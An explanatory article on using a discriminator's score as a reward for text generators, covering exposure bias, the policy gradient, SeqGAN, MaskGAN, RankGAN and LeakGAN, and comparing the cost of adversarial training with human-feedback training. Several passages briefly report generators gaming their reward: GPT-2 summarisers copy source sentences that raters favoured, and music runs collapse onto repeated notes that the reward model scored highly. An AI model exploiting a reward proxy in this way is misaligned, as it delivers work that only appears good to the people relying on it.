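# Generative adversarial training as a reward for text generators, and its promise as a cheaper substitute for human feedback

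## How a text generator is trained, and what a discriminator adds

Generative adversarial training is a machine-learning method in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces examples, and the discriminator estimates whether an example is real data or came from the generator. That estimate serves as the generator's training signal. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method and tested it on images, including handwritten digits and faces. Researchers later applied it to text, where maximum likelihood training, a simpler and much more common method, was already in use. The first arguments for a discriminator were about the flaws of maximum likelihood training.

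### Training on the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the step repeats. The probability $q(x)$ of a whole text $x$ made of the words $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is therefore a product:

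$$q(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Maximum likelihood training takes existing text and adjusts the model's parameters to make this product as large as possible. In practice the training program minimises its negative logarithm, the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each word of the corpus contributes one term, so a single page of text yields hundreds of small corrections. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in the survey *Neural Text Generation*, credit the method with faster convergence and more robust training than the alternatives. It is still in use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes current practice, in which a language model first learns to continue text from a large corpus (pretraining). It then goes through supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same per-token training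 to chosen example answers. The reward-based stages come after that.

The usual measure of such a model is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, $\exp(L/T)$. Lower perplexity is better. Suppose a model gives the words of a three-word sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) reports a perplexity of 5,725 for random guessing and 42 for a model trained by maximum likelihood, measured on a collection of news sentences with a vocabulary of about 5,700 words.

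Perplexity on human text measures prediction, though, and a good predictor can still write badly. Much depends on how the sampling procedure picks words. One common control is the temperature $\tau$. If $u_w$ is the raw score that the network computes for word $w$, the probability of picking $w$ is

$$\frac{\exp(u_w/\tau)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(u_{w'}/\tau)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Lower temperatures therefore produce safer but less varied text.

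In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that both extremes can fail badly with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year. When they searched for the most probable continuation of a passage about unicorns, the output got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities instead made the output drift into nonsense. They attributed part of the problem to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of words that are each improbable but together get picked too often. Their remedy was to cut off the tail at sampling time, which requires no new training.

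### Exposure bias

An older diagnosis was that the training itself is at fault. During maximum likelihood training, the model predicts each word of a human-written text from the words before it, but when it generates text, it predicts each word from its own earlier output. If one of its words is odd, the model has to continue a text unlike any in its training data, which makes another error more likely. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described this mismatch and how errors accumulate along the sequence. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named it exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real data.

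Scheduled sampling, Bengio and colleagues' fix for this problem, randomly chooses for each word whether the model sees the true previous word or one it generated itself, and the share of its own words grows as training goes on. On image captions, the method raised BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference captions in runs of up to four words, from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding the model only its own words from the start lowered the score to 11.2.

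It is hard to say how much of that gain came from correcting exposure bias. As a control, the same team fed in words chosen uniformly at random, which should do little to prepare a model for its own mistakes, and still scored 29.2. On CIDEr, another caption score, random words produced more than half of the improvement.

Another flaw in scheduled sampling is that its targets come from a fixed text, regardless of what the model has written. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the original, so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice. Avoiding this requires something that can judge the text the model actually produced.

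### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning can use such a judgement to train the generator. It treats the generator as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Each action is the choice of a next word, and the finished text earns a number, the reward. Training raises the probability of texts that earn a high reward. This requires only a score for whatever the generator wrote, not a correct next word. Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU and similar measures of overlap with a reference as the score. In human feedback training (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built one by asking people to pick the best of four continuations. Where a program can check an answer, for instance by running code, the result can be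 the reward. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) presents both kinds of reward as instances of the same objective.

A generator that only chases reward will tend to find texts that score well for the wrong reasons. Most recipes therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $q_0(x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to a text and $r(x)$ the raw reward, then Ziegler and colleagues train on

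$$R(x) = r(x) - \beta \log \frac{q(x)}{q_0(x)}$$

where all probabilities are conditional on the prompt and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A text that the trained model has made ten times as likely as before loses about $2.3\beta$. The penalty keeps the output varied and coherent, and it keeps the generator close to the kind of text on which the reward model had its training. The same formula, averaged over prompts and outputs, still appears as the standard objective in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

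### The adversarial game

A discriminator is another possible source of reward, and it comes with its own theory. Let $p$ be the distribution of the reference texts, so that $p(x)$ is how often text $x$ occurs among them, and let $q$ be the generator's distribution as before. The discriminator $D$ takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the text is a reference text. Goodfellow and colleagues set the two networks against each other over a single quantity:

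$$\min_{q} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The first term is large when the discriminator gives high scores to reference texts, and the second is large when it gives low scores to generated ones. The discriminator is trained to increase the sum, and the generator is trained to decrease it. The generator affects only the second term, so it can lower the sum only by producing texts that score high. In the paper's analogy, the generator is a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator is the police, and both improve until nobody can tell the counterfeit notes from real ones.

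The training program draws a batch of reference examples and a batch of fresh generator output, and updates the discriminator to separate them. After $k$ of these updates, it draws new output and updates the generator once against the current discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, which takes the least computation. In practice, they also trained the generator to maximise $\log D(x)$ instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(x))$. A poor generator's output is easy to spot, so $D(x)$ is close to 0, where $\log(1 - D(x))$ is nearly flat and the generator learns almost nothing from it. Maximising $\log D(x)$ has the same end point but gives a much larger gradient early in training.

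It is easy to work out what a perfect discriminator would answer. For any one text $x$, the discriminator's choice of $D(x)$ contributes $p(x) \log D(x) + q(x) \log(1 - D(x))$ to the sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 - D(x))$, and hence

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

In a toy language with only two sentences, A ("It rained today") and B ("It hailed today"), the reference texts are 80% A and 20% B, so $p = (0.8, 0.2)$. An untrained generator writes each half the time, so $q = (0.5, 0.5)$. The best discriminator then scores A at $0.8/1.3 = 0.615$ and B at $0.2/0.7 = 0.286$, so the generator raises its average score by writing A more often. The table shows how the generator changes from there.

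| Generator's distribution (A, B) | Best score for A | Best score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 0.444 | 1.000 |

When $q$ equals $p$, as in the middle row, every text scores 0.5, so the scores don't push the generator to change. The bottom row shows why the discriminator needs regular updates. If the scores in the first row stayed fixed, the generator would maximize its score by writing A every time, earning 0.615 per attempt. A discriminator retrained on that output lowers A's score to 0.444 and gives B a score of 1, which pushes the generator back towards variety.

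Both sentences in the example are good English, but B starts with less than half the score of A. This is because the discriminator measures how common a text is among the references relative to how often the generator already writes it, not how good the text is. It would give a high score to a flawed sentence that appears in the references but that the generator rarely writes, and zero to an excellent sentence that the references lack.

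Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against a perfect discriminator, the sum reaches its lowest possible value, $-\log 4 \approx -1.386$, only when $q$ equals $p$. For any other $q$, the sum is higher by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. In the two-sentence example, the sum starts at about $-1.285$. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to $q = p$, assuming that both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the updates act on $q$ directly. Real training instead adjusts the parameters of a finite network. The paper acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover this case and cites good results in practice.

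Maximum likelihood training has the same ideal end point, since the cross-entropy loss averaged over the reference distribution is also lowest when $q$ equals $p$. The two methods differ when the generator falls short of that ideal, as every real one does. The cross-entropy loss averages only over reference texts, while the adversarial objective includes an average over the generator's own output, so it can penalize flaws that appear only during generation. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues argue that adversarial training avoids exposure bias in this sense, because the model learns while sampling from itself.

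### What the method needs, and why people first wanted it

Adversarial training requires a collection of reference texts, a generator, and a discriminator that trains alongside the generator. The training program automatically labels each text "reference" or "generated" according to its source, so nobody has to rate outputs. Training from human feedback requires people to read and compare outputs before there is a reward model to train against. The adversarial method still depends on the people who wrote the reference texts.

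*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which set the pattern for adversarial text generation, was motivated by exposure bias and the shortcomings of scheduled sampling, not by saving on human raters. Yu and colleagues argue that a score for the whole sequence would solve the problem. Machine translation has such a score in BLEU, but poems and chatbots may not have one, so a discriminator can supply it. Because words are discrete, the generator cannot receive the discriminator's signal the way an image generator does, so Yu and colleagues passed the score back as a reinforcement-learning reward.

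A survey by Lu and colleagues two years later covers the history in the same order. It presents adversarial training as one of the solutions proposed for exposure bias, beginning with SeqGAN and continuing with variants (MaliGAN, RankGAN, LeakGAN) that mostly fix faults in SeqGAN.

The argument that adversarial training could save on human ratings came later, once people had begun to train language models on such ratings. SeqGAN predates the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues by three years. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an essay about an attempt to repeat those experiments with music and poetry in the winter of 2019–2020, notes that reinforcement learning may need millions of samples, more than anyone has the patience to rate. The solution was still a reward model fitted to a few thousand human choices. The essay compares this model to a discriminator because it is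 a network that replaces the human judge and can score as many samples as training requires.

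## Why a discriminator looked cheaper than human ratings

Human feedback costs money because people have to read and judge a model's outputs, and the cost depends on how many they read. The procedure that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 already keeps that number far below the number of outputs used in training, so a discriminator can save at most the cost of the ratings the procedure still needs.

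### The human-feedback loop

Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The loop has four steps:

1. The starting model writes four outputs for each prompt, and a person picks the best one. With four options instead of two, the person gets more use out of the time spent reading the prompt.
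2. The training program fits a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which returns a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$.
3. The generator trains by reinforcement learning against the reward model, with the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This step used 2 million outputs, and no person read them.
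4. If the generator's outputs have changed a lot, people compare a batch of the new ones, the program refits the reward model, and training continues.

In step 2, the reward model's four numbers become probabilities. The probability that the person picks output $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

and the program adjusts the reward model to make the actual choices more probable. If the four outputs score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the formula gives the first a 61% chance of being the favourite and the second 22%. If the person picked the second, the update raises its score and lowers the others. Ziegler and colleagues asked for choices because people struggled to give consistent marks. When they tried marks from 1 to 10, the raters' standards shifted during training as the outputs changed.

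Step 4 is needed because the reward model has learned only from the kind of text that people have compared, and its scores become unreliable once the generator writes something quite different. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected ratings throughout the run, refitting the reward model 19 times and pausing the program whenever the ratings fell behind schedule. About two thirds of the time, raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained on the same number of ratings, all collected at the start. For the style tasks, the timing of the ratings made no difference.

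### Where people's time goes

The style tasks needed about 5,000 human comparisons. With that many, raters preferred the trained model to the starting model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness, and using 20,000 hardly helped. The main summarisation models used 60,000.

These counts leave out much of the work. Ziegler and colleagues hired freelancers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and wrote instructions and about 100 worked examples for them. A small group of trusted raters first answered a set of benchmark questions. Scale AI then mixed those questions into the real ones and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. Ziegler and colleagues warn that for a short training run, this quality control can easily take more human effort than the ratings themselves.

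The ratings were also noisy. Two raters shown the same four options picked the same one 38% of the time for cheerfulness and 46% of the time for Reddit summaries, compared with 25% for random choice. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time.

Collecting ratings during training made all this harder. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), ratings typically had to come back within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale AI had identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices could already have been used to train the reward model.

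Paid ratings also did not reliably reflect the judgement the researchers wanted. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. The researchers thought the reference summaries captured the message better, and they suspected that raters had taken a shortcut, since a copied sentence is quick to check.

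A discriminator trained on those reference summaries would probably have punished the copying, because almost none of their sentences appear word for word in the source. So reference texts might be an appealing source of reward for reasons other than price. But imitating them can make summaries less accurate. For a model fine-tuned directly on the references, 19 of 30 news summaries and 8 of 30 Reddit summaries were entirely accurate, compared with 29 and 26 for the model that copied.

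### One person's attempt

In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the independent writer Gwern worked alone, using OpenAI's published code, a smaller GPT-2 and two consumer graphics cards. The model wrote folk tunes in ABC, a plain-text music notation, and each rating meant listening to two clips of about ten seconds. Gwern managed around 200 ratings an hour before needing a break, and could not do anything else at the same time without forgetting the first clip.

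The 23 rounds of training and rating took about 7,400 ratings and more than 40 hours of listening. A script rated about 18,000 more pairs in which at least one tune was broken or endlessly repetitive. In a final blind test, Gwern preferred the tuned model's output in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, which is close enough to half that the training may have made no difference.

Many runs ended with the generator repeating a note or short phrase that the reward model scored highly. A run could take a day and often exposed only one such flaw for Gwern to rate and correct. Gwern mainly suspected that there were too few ratings, but the type of comparison may also have mattered. Ziegler and colleagues' raters compared continuations of the same passage, so each choice isolated a small difference, whereas Gwern compared unrelated tunes. The automatic ratings may also have trained the reward model to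 detect broken notation instead of dull music. With so many possible causes, we can't tell from the experiment how many ratings music would need.

Gwern guessed that one to ten million ratings would be needed. At two ratings a minute, a million would take more than 8,333 hours and cost over $83,333 at $10 an hour, which the essay considers far too much. Among other things, it proposes getting free comparisons by pairing real tunes with the output of weak music generators and always marking the real tune as the winner. These are essentially the labels used to train a discriminator. However, Gwern wanted human ratings to follow, and doubted that discriminators learn a general notion of quality. When Gwern ranked real pictures with a discriminator from an earlier image project, odd outliers appeared at both ends of the ranking.

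### The argument for a discriminator

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) argued for doing without human raters. They noted that automatic scores such as BLEU correlate poorly with human judgement and can make text worse when a model trains on them. They took the results of Ziegler and colleagues as evidence that a model can write very well if the reward is good enough. But they wrote that using human judgement as the reward was "obviously not a viable solution in practice", and saw adversarial training as the natural alternative. As evidence that a network can do the judging, they could also cite earlier work in which discriminators told human from machine text with about 97% accuracy, both on long articles and on summaries.

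This argument misdescribes the rival method. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human comparisons and used a reward model to score the training outputs. Scialom and colleagues write that Ziegler's team rewarded the system directly with human judgement, but that would have required people to judge all 2 million training outputs, which is impractical.

Ziegler and colleagues had tested how much is lost by using a learned reward model instead of rating every output. They replaced the human rater with a sentiment classifier, so that they could also use its score directly as the reward. A reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices worked nearly as well as using its score on every output. A person's preferences may be harder to learn than a classifier's choices, so this was a favourable test, but it shows that a reward doesn't have to come from a person each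 time.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a more careful case in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*. They compared their proposal, Reinforcement Learning with Generative Adversarial Feedback (RLGAF), with human feedback and a reward model, which was by then the standard method, and tried it on small language models. In RLGAF, a discriminator replaces both the raters and the reward model. It needs no ranked outputs, only expert-written answers to compare with the generator's own.

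The most convincing argument for a discriminator is that it retrains on new output in every round, so its scores keep up with the generator without any new human labelling. To achieve the same with human feedback, people would have to rank new outputs after every round, a step that gave Ziegler and colleagues a lot of trouble.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that raters often lack the expertise to judge a specialised answer, or to notice when a plausible answer is wrong. A discriminator only partly avoids this problem, because an expert must still write the reference answers. Zhang and colleagues object to supervised fine-tuning partly because expert answers take considerable effort to collect, yet their discriminator learns from the same dataset of answers as their fine-tuned models. They would have to argue that the discriminator needs fewer answers.

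### What the ratings cost

Assuming a rating takes 30 seconds and the rater earns $15 an hour, each human rating costs 12.5 cents.

| What people rate | Ratings | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for a style task | 5,000 | 42 | $625 |
| Comparisons for summarisation | 60,000 | 500 | $7,500 |
| A million training samples, directly | 1,000,000 | 8,333 | $125,000 |
| All samples in a run of 2 million, directly | 2,000,000 | 16,667 | $250,000 |

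For a run of a million samples, the reward model cuts the cost from $125,000 to $7,500. A discriminator can then save at most the remaining $7,500, or 6% of the original cost. The argument in *ColdGANs* is persuasive because of the larger figure, but the reward model had already removed most of that cost.

Thirty seconds is optimistic for summaries. A 500-token Reddit post with four 75-token summaries is roughly 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read. At that speed, 60,000 comparisons cost $37,500. Direct rating would also be slower, so the reward model would still account for most of the saving.

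Prices published in 2025 are in the same range. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building reward models, reports that a human-annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators together made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, which suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 annotations, costing between $8,000 and $80,000. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), a comparison of fine-tuning methods, cites an older estimate of $0.50 to $1 per human-annotated example. At the prices in these two papers, 60,000 comparisons would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

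A serious effort to train a current model can cost much more. Lambert writes that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, because teams collect it repeatedly as the model changes, write very detailed instructions and usually go through specialist data companies. A discriminator that could replace this process would therefore be valuable.

But a discriminator now also has to be compared with alternatives that cost less than human raters. Lambert notes that many new teams skip human data and use ready-made reward models or AI feedback, where a language model does the rating. *Balancing the Budget* puts annotation by a language model at $0.001 to $0.01 per example. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on human and synthetic preference data bought with the same budget. Models trained on synthetic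 data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Models trained on human data matched them on helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and did not match them on summarisation at any budget tested.

Teams can also buy fewer ratings. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels all the examples, and people correct only those it probably got wrong.

### What the saving has to pay for

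Reference texts are free if they already exist. The Reddit posts, for instance, came with summaries that a discriminator could have used. Otherwise, someone has to be paid to write the texts. If a summary takes ten minutes to write, again at $15 an hour, it costs $2.50, and the $7,500 saved on ratings pays for 3,000 summaries. If the task calls for a specialist who charges $60 an hour and needs half an hour per answer, the same $7,500 pays for 250 answers.

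Ziegler and colleagues were interested in human feedback for tasks where example texts are missing or insufficient. A rater can fairly easily pick the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. To train a discriminator for the same task, someone would first have to collect vividly descriptive continuations, and choosing them is itself a kind of rating.

Adversarial training and human feedback both keep a second network in memory, but a discriminator has to train, while a finished reward model only has to score text. Training takes several times as much memory. Zhang and colleagues, who had a single A100 graphics card, could update the generator on only one sample at a time, and training was so slow that they limited it to 570 reference examples at most. Their human-feedback baseline used a reward model that others had already trained and published, so they didn't need to collect any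 ratings.

The extra computation need not be expensive. *Balancing the Budget* reports fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 short examples in about an hour, on a graphics card that rents for $1.75 an hour. At that rate, training a discriminator of the same size on 4 million short texts, half generated and half reference, would cost about $700.

Failed runs are probably the bigger cost, because they use up researchers' time. In Zhang and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the discriminator learned much faster than the generator. Once it classified almost everything the generator wrote as fake, the generator stopped learning. They say that fixing such problems takes a lot of time and repeated tuning, more than they could manage. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, another assumption, then $7,500 pays for 75 hours, or about two working weeks. Human feedback can fail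 in similar ways, as Gwern's collapsing runs show, so only the extra trouble a discriminator causes counts against it.

Ziegler and colleagues found that interleaving data collection, reward-model training and reinforcement learning made their system much harder to build and debug, and that a bug in any part broke the whole run. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting ratings, fitting the reward model, freezing it while the generator trains, and only then collecting more ratings. A discriminator removes the wait for raters, but it can't stay frozen for long, so adversarial training keeps the interleaving, and the added difficulty seems hard to avoid.

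## Passing a discriminator's score back through discrete words

Training a generator with a discriminator requires turning the discriminator's score into changes to the generator's parameters. For images, these changes can be calculated by differentiating the score, but a text generator picks discrete words, and that step can't be differentiated. The systems that researchers built between 2016 and 2018 differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

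### Why the image method fails

An image generator outputs pixel values, which vary continuously. The discriminator is differentiable, so the program can calculate how the discriminator's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule layer by layer to convert this into a small change to each of the generator's parameters.

A word can't be changed slightly. The same calculation may show which small shift in the numbers representing "cat" would raise the score, but Yu and colleagues point out that probably no word in the vocabulary matches the shifted numbers.

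The generator's probabilities vary smoothly, but the discriminator's score does not change smoothly with them, because the program samples a word before the text is scored. Suppose the generator gives "cat" a probability of 0.25, and the program picks "cat" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.25. Raising the probability to 0.26 changes the pick only if the random number lies between 0.25 and 0.26. Otherwise, the text and its score stay the same. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (Kusner and Hernández-Lobato, 2016) explains that this is why gradients passed back through discrete data are always zero.

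SeqGAN's discriminator also scores only finished texts, so the generator gets a single score to guide all 20 word choices in a 20-word sentence. A half-finished sentence has no obvious score, since "The bank was" could turn into a good sentence or a bad one. Yu and colleagues compare this to chess and Go, where a player may give up an immediate gain to win later.

### The policy gradient

The policy gradient avoids differentiating the score. The generator's parameters, written $\theta$, have no effect on the score of a given text, but they do determine how often the generator writes it. The average reward is

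$$J(\theta) = \sum_x q_\theta(x) R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is the discriminator's score and the discriminator stays fixed during the update. Only $q_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_x R(x) \nabla q_\theta(x) = \sum_x q_\theta(x) R(x) \nabla \log q_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\theta}[R(x) \nabla \log q_\theta(x)]$$

The middle step uses the identity $\nabla \log q = \nabla q / q$. The result is an average over the generator's own texts, so the program can estimate it by sampling a few texts and scoring them. It then raises the probability of each text in proportion to its score.

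The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its words, so the update reaches each word separately. If the generator chose word $w$ with probability $q_w$, the derivatives with respect to the raw scores $u$ are

$$\frac{\partial \log q_w}{\partial u_w} = 1 - q_w, \qquad \frac{\partial \log q_w}{\partial u_v} = -q_v \quad \text{for every other word } v$$

A positive reward therefore raises the raw score of the chosen word and lowers the others.

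This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the right gradient over many samples, but a single sample can be far off. In the toy language from the first section, the untrained generator writes A and B equally often, and their scores are 0.615 and 0.286. If the program samples A, the estimated push on A's raw score is $0.615 \times 0.5 = 0.31$. If it samples B, the estimate is $0.286 \times (-0.5) = -0.14$. The correct value is the average of the two, 0.08. The first estimate is almost four times too large, and the second has the wrong sign.

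The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\theta}[(R(x) - b) \nabla \log q_\theta(x)]$$

The probabilities of all texts always sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log q_\theta(x)$ is zero, and subtracting a constant from the score leaves the average gradient unchanged. The average score in the toy language is 0.45. With that as the baseline, sampling either A or B gives a gradient of 0.08, so the noise is gone. With more than two options, a baseline generally removes only part of the noise. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sampled variable, which is a serious problem when each word is a choice among thousands.

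### SeqGAN

The plain formula gives every word in a text the same reward. If the generator writes "The cat sat on the of", the low score pushes down all six words, although only the last is wrong. This evens out over time, because "The cat sat on the" also appears in sentences that score well, but it takes many samples. SeqGAN estimates a separate reward for each word. Its training runs as follows:

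1. The generator, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word, goes through maximum likelihood training on the reference texts.
2. The generator writes a batch of texts, and the discriminator trains to tell them from the reference texts. The discriminator is a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in windows of neighbouring words.
3. The generator writes a new text. After each word $w_t$, the program stops and has the generator complete the text $N$ times. The discriminator scores the completions, and their average becomes the reward for $w_t$. The last word needs no completions, because the text is already finished.
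4. The program updates the generator by the policy gradient, using the separate reward for each word.
5. After one or more of these updates, the generator writes fresh examples, as many as there are reference texts, and the discriminator trains again. The program then returns to step 3.

The reward in step 3 is

$$Q_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D(x^{(n)})$$

where every $x^{(n)}$ begins with the same words $w_1, \dots, w_t$ and the generator samples the rest. The program then uses $Q_t$ in place of $R(x)$ for word $w_t$.

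Suppose the generator has written "The bank raised" and picks "interest", which had a probability of 0.25. The discriminator scores four completions at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the mean is 0.5. If the baseline is 0.3, the word has an advantage of 0.2, and the push on its raw score is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.15$. Another word with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of $-0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.10$, and a third word with the remaining 0.25 gets $-0.05$. If the program changed the raw scores by these amounts, the probability of "interest" would rise from 0.25 to about 0.30.

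SeqGAN had no baseline, so the push in this example would have been $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. Since the discriminator's scores are never negative, SeqGAN pushes up every word it samples, even one that leads to poor sentences. The poor word becomes less likely only because better words get larger pushes when they are sampled.

Four completions also give only a rough estimate. With scores this spread out, the standard error of the mean is about 0.13, compared with an advantage of 0.2. Sixteen completions would halve the error but take four times as much compute.

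This extra computation is the method's main drawback. With four completions per prefix, a 20-word sentence requires 76 completions, or 760 extra words. A 40-word sentence requires 3,120 extra words, because the number grows with the square of the length. A 500-word answer would require about half a million extra words.

Step 1 is also hard to skip. When Yu and colleagues stopped the maximum likelihood training after 20 epochs (passes through the data), well before it had converged, adversarial training improved the generator only slowly and unstably. The discriminator easily recognised the nearly random output, so almost every word received the same low reward.

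### Scoring each word

If the discriminator can score an unfinished text, the program doesn't need to generate completions. In ScratchGAN (de Masson d'Autume et al.), for example, a recurrent discriminator scores each prefix as the generator produces it, so one pass through the text gives a reward for every word.

However, a prefix that looks real so far may still be a dead end. These methods therefore usually reward a word with the sum of its own score and later ones, counting distant scores less:

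$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the score at word $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A word that scores well but leads to poor continuations ends up with a low total.

*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) makes scoring each word easier by changing the task. It blanks out some of the words in a real text, and the generator fills them in from left to right, with access to the words on both sides. The discriminator estimates the probability that each filled-in word is the original, and the logarithm of that probability is the reward. A word with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of $-0.11$, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets $-2.3$. One odd word in an otherwise convincing passage can therefore get a low reward of its own.

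The discriminator must also receive the original text with the blanks left in. Fedus and colleagues give the example "the director director guided the series". One "director" must be wrong, but the original might have been "the associate director guided the series" or "the director expertly guided the series". Without knowing which words were given, the discriminator assigned both occurrences of "director" the same probability, so the generator did not get the right penalty for the repetition.

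MaskGAN also has a critic, an extra output on the discriminator that predicts the total reward still to come. This prediction serves as the baseline and, unlike a constant, varies with the position in the text. Fedus and colleagues report that the critic cut the variance of the gradient estimates by a factor of about ten and substantially improved training. This is good evidence that noise was a large part of the difficulty. The generator still needed long pretraining, first as an ordinary language model and then on filling in blanks by maximum likelihood, with 500 runs to choose the settings.

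They also considered scoring every word the generator could have chosen at each position, instead of only the one it chose. This removes the randomness of the choice at that position. But their news corpus had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so a 20-word text would need 200,000 scores instead of 20.

Filling blanks is easier than writing from scratch because the surrounding words are real. If the program blanks out the whole text, the task becomes ordinary language modelling and this advantage disappears.

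### Rankings and leaked features

Even a timely reward can be useless if it is almost zero. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with two discriminators that rank three faulty sentences in the same order. One scores them at $10^{-10}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-20}$, and the other at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A generator learns much faster from the second discriminator, even though the first separates real from fake more sharply.

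RankGAN, which Lin, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, replaces the discriminator's real-or-fake estimate with a ranking. A network turns each sentence into a vector. The program compares the generated sentence $s$ with a human-written reference sentence $u$ by computing $\alpha(s|u)$, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is close to 1 when they point the same way. It does the same for a comparison set of human-written sentences, and the generated sentence's score is

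$$P(s|u) = \frac{e^{\gamma \alpha(s|u)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\gamma \alpha(s'|u)}}$$

where the sum covers the generated sentence and the comparison set, and $\gamma$ here sets how strongly the score favours the closest match. The final reward is the average over several references. The ranking network trains to put human sentences above generated ones, and the generator trains to reverse the order.

If the generated sentence has a cosine of 0.4 and the single human sentence in the comparison set has 0.7, the generated sentence scores 0.43 when $\gamma = 1$ and 0.05 when $\gamma = 10$. Cosines lie between $-1$ and 1, so with one comparison sentence and $\gamma = 1$, no generated sentence can score below 0.12. This minimum keeps the reward from vanishing, but it shrinks as $\gamma$ grows.

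RankGAN still scores only finished sentences and uses SeqGAN's method of completing partial sentences to pass the reward back to each word. It needs more computation than SeqGAN because it also has to sample reference and comparison sentences. Its theory is weaker as well. Lin and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the generator matches human writing, but acknowledge that how training reaches it is an open problem.

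Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, argued that a single number also carries too little information. Before computing its final score, their discriminator condenses the text into a vector of features (1,720 in one experiment). Their system, LeakGAN, passes this vector to the generator after every word. They call this a leak because the generator normally has no access to the discriminator's features.

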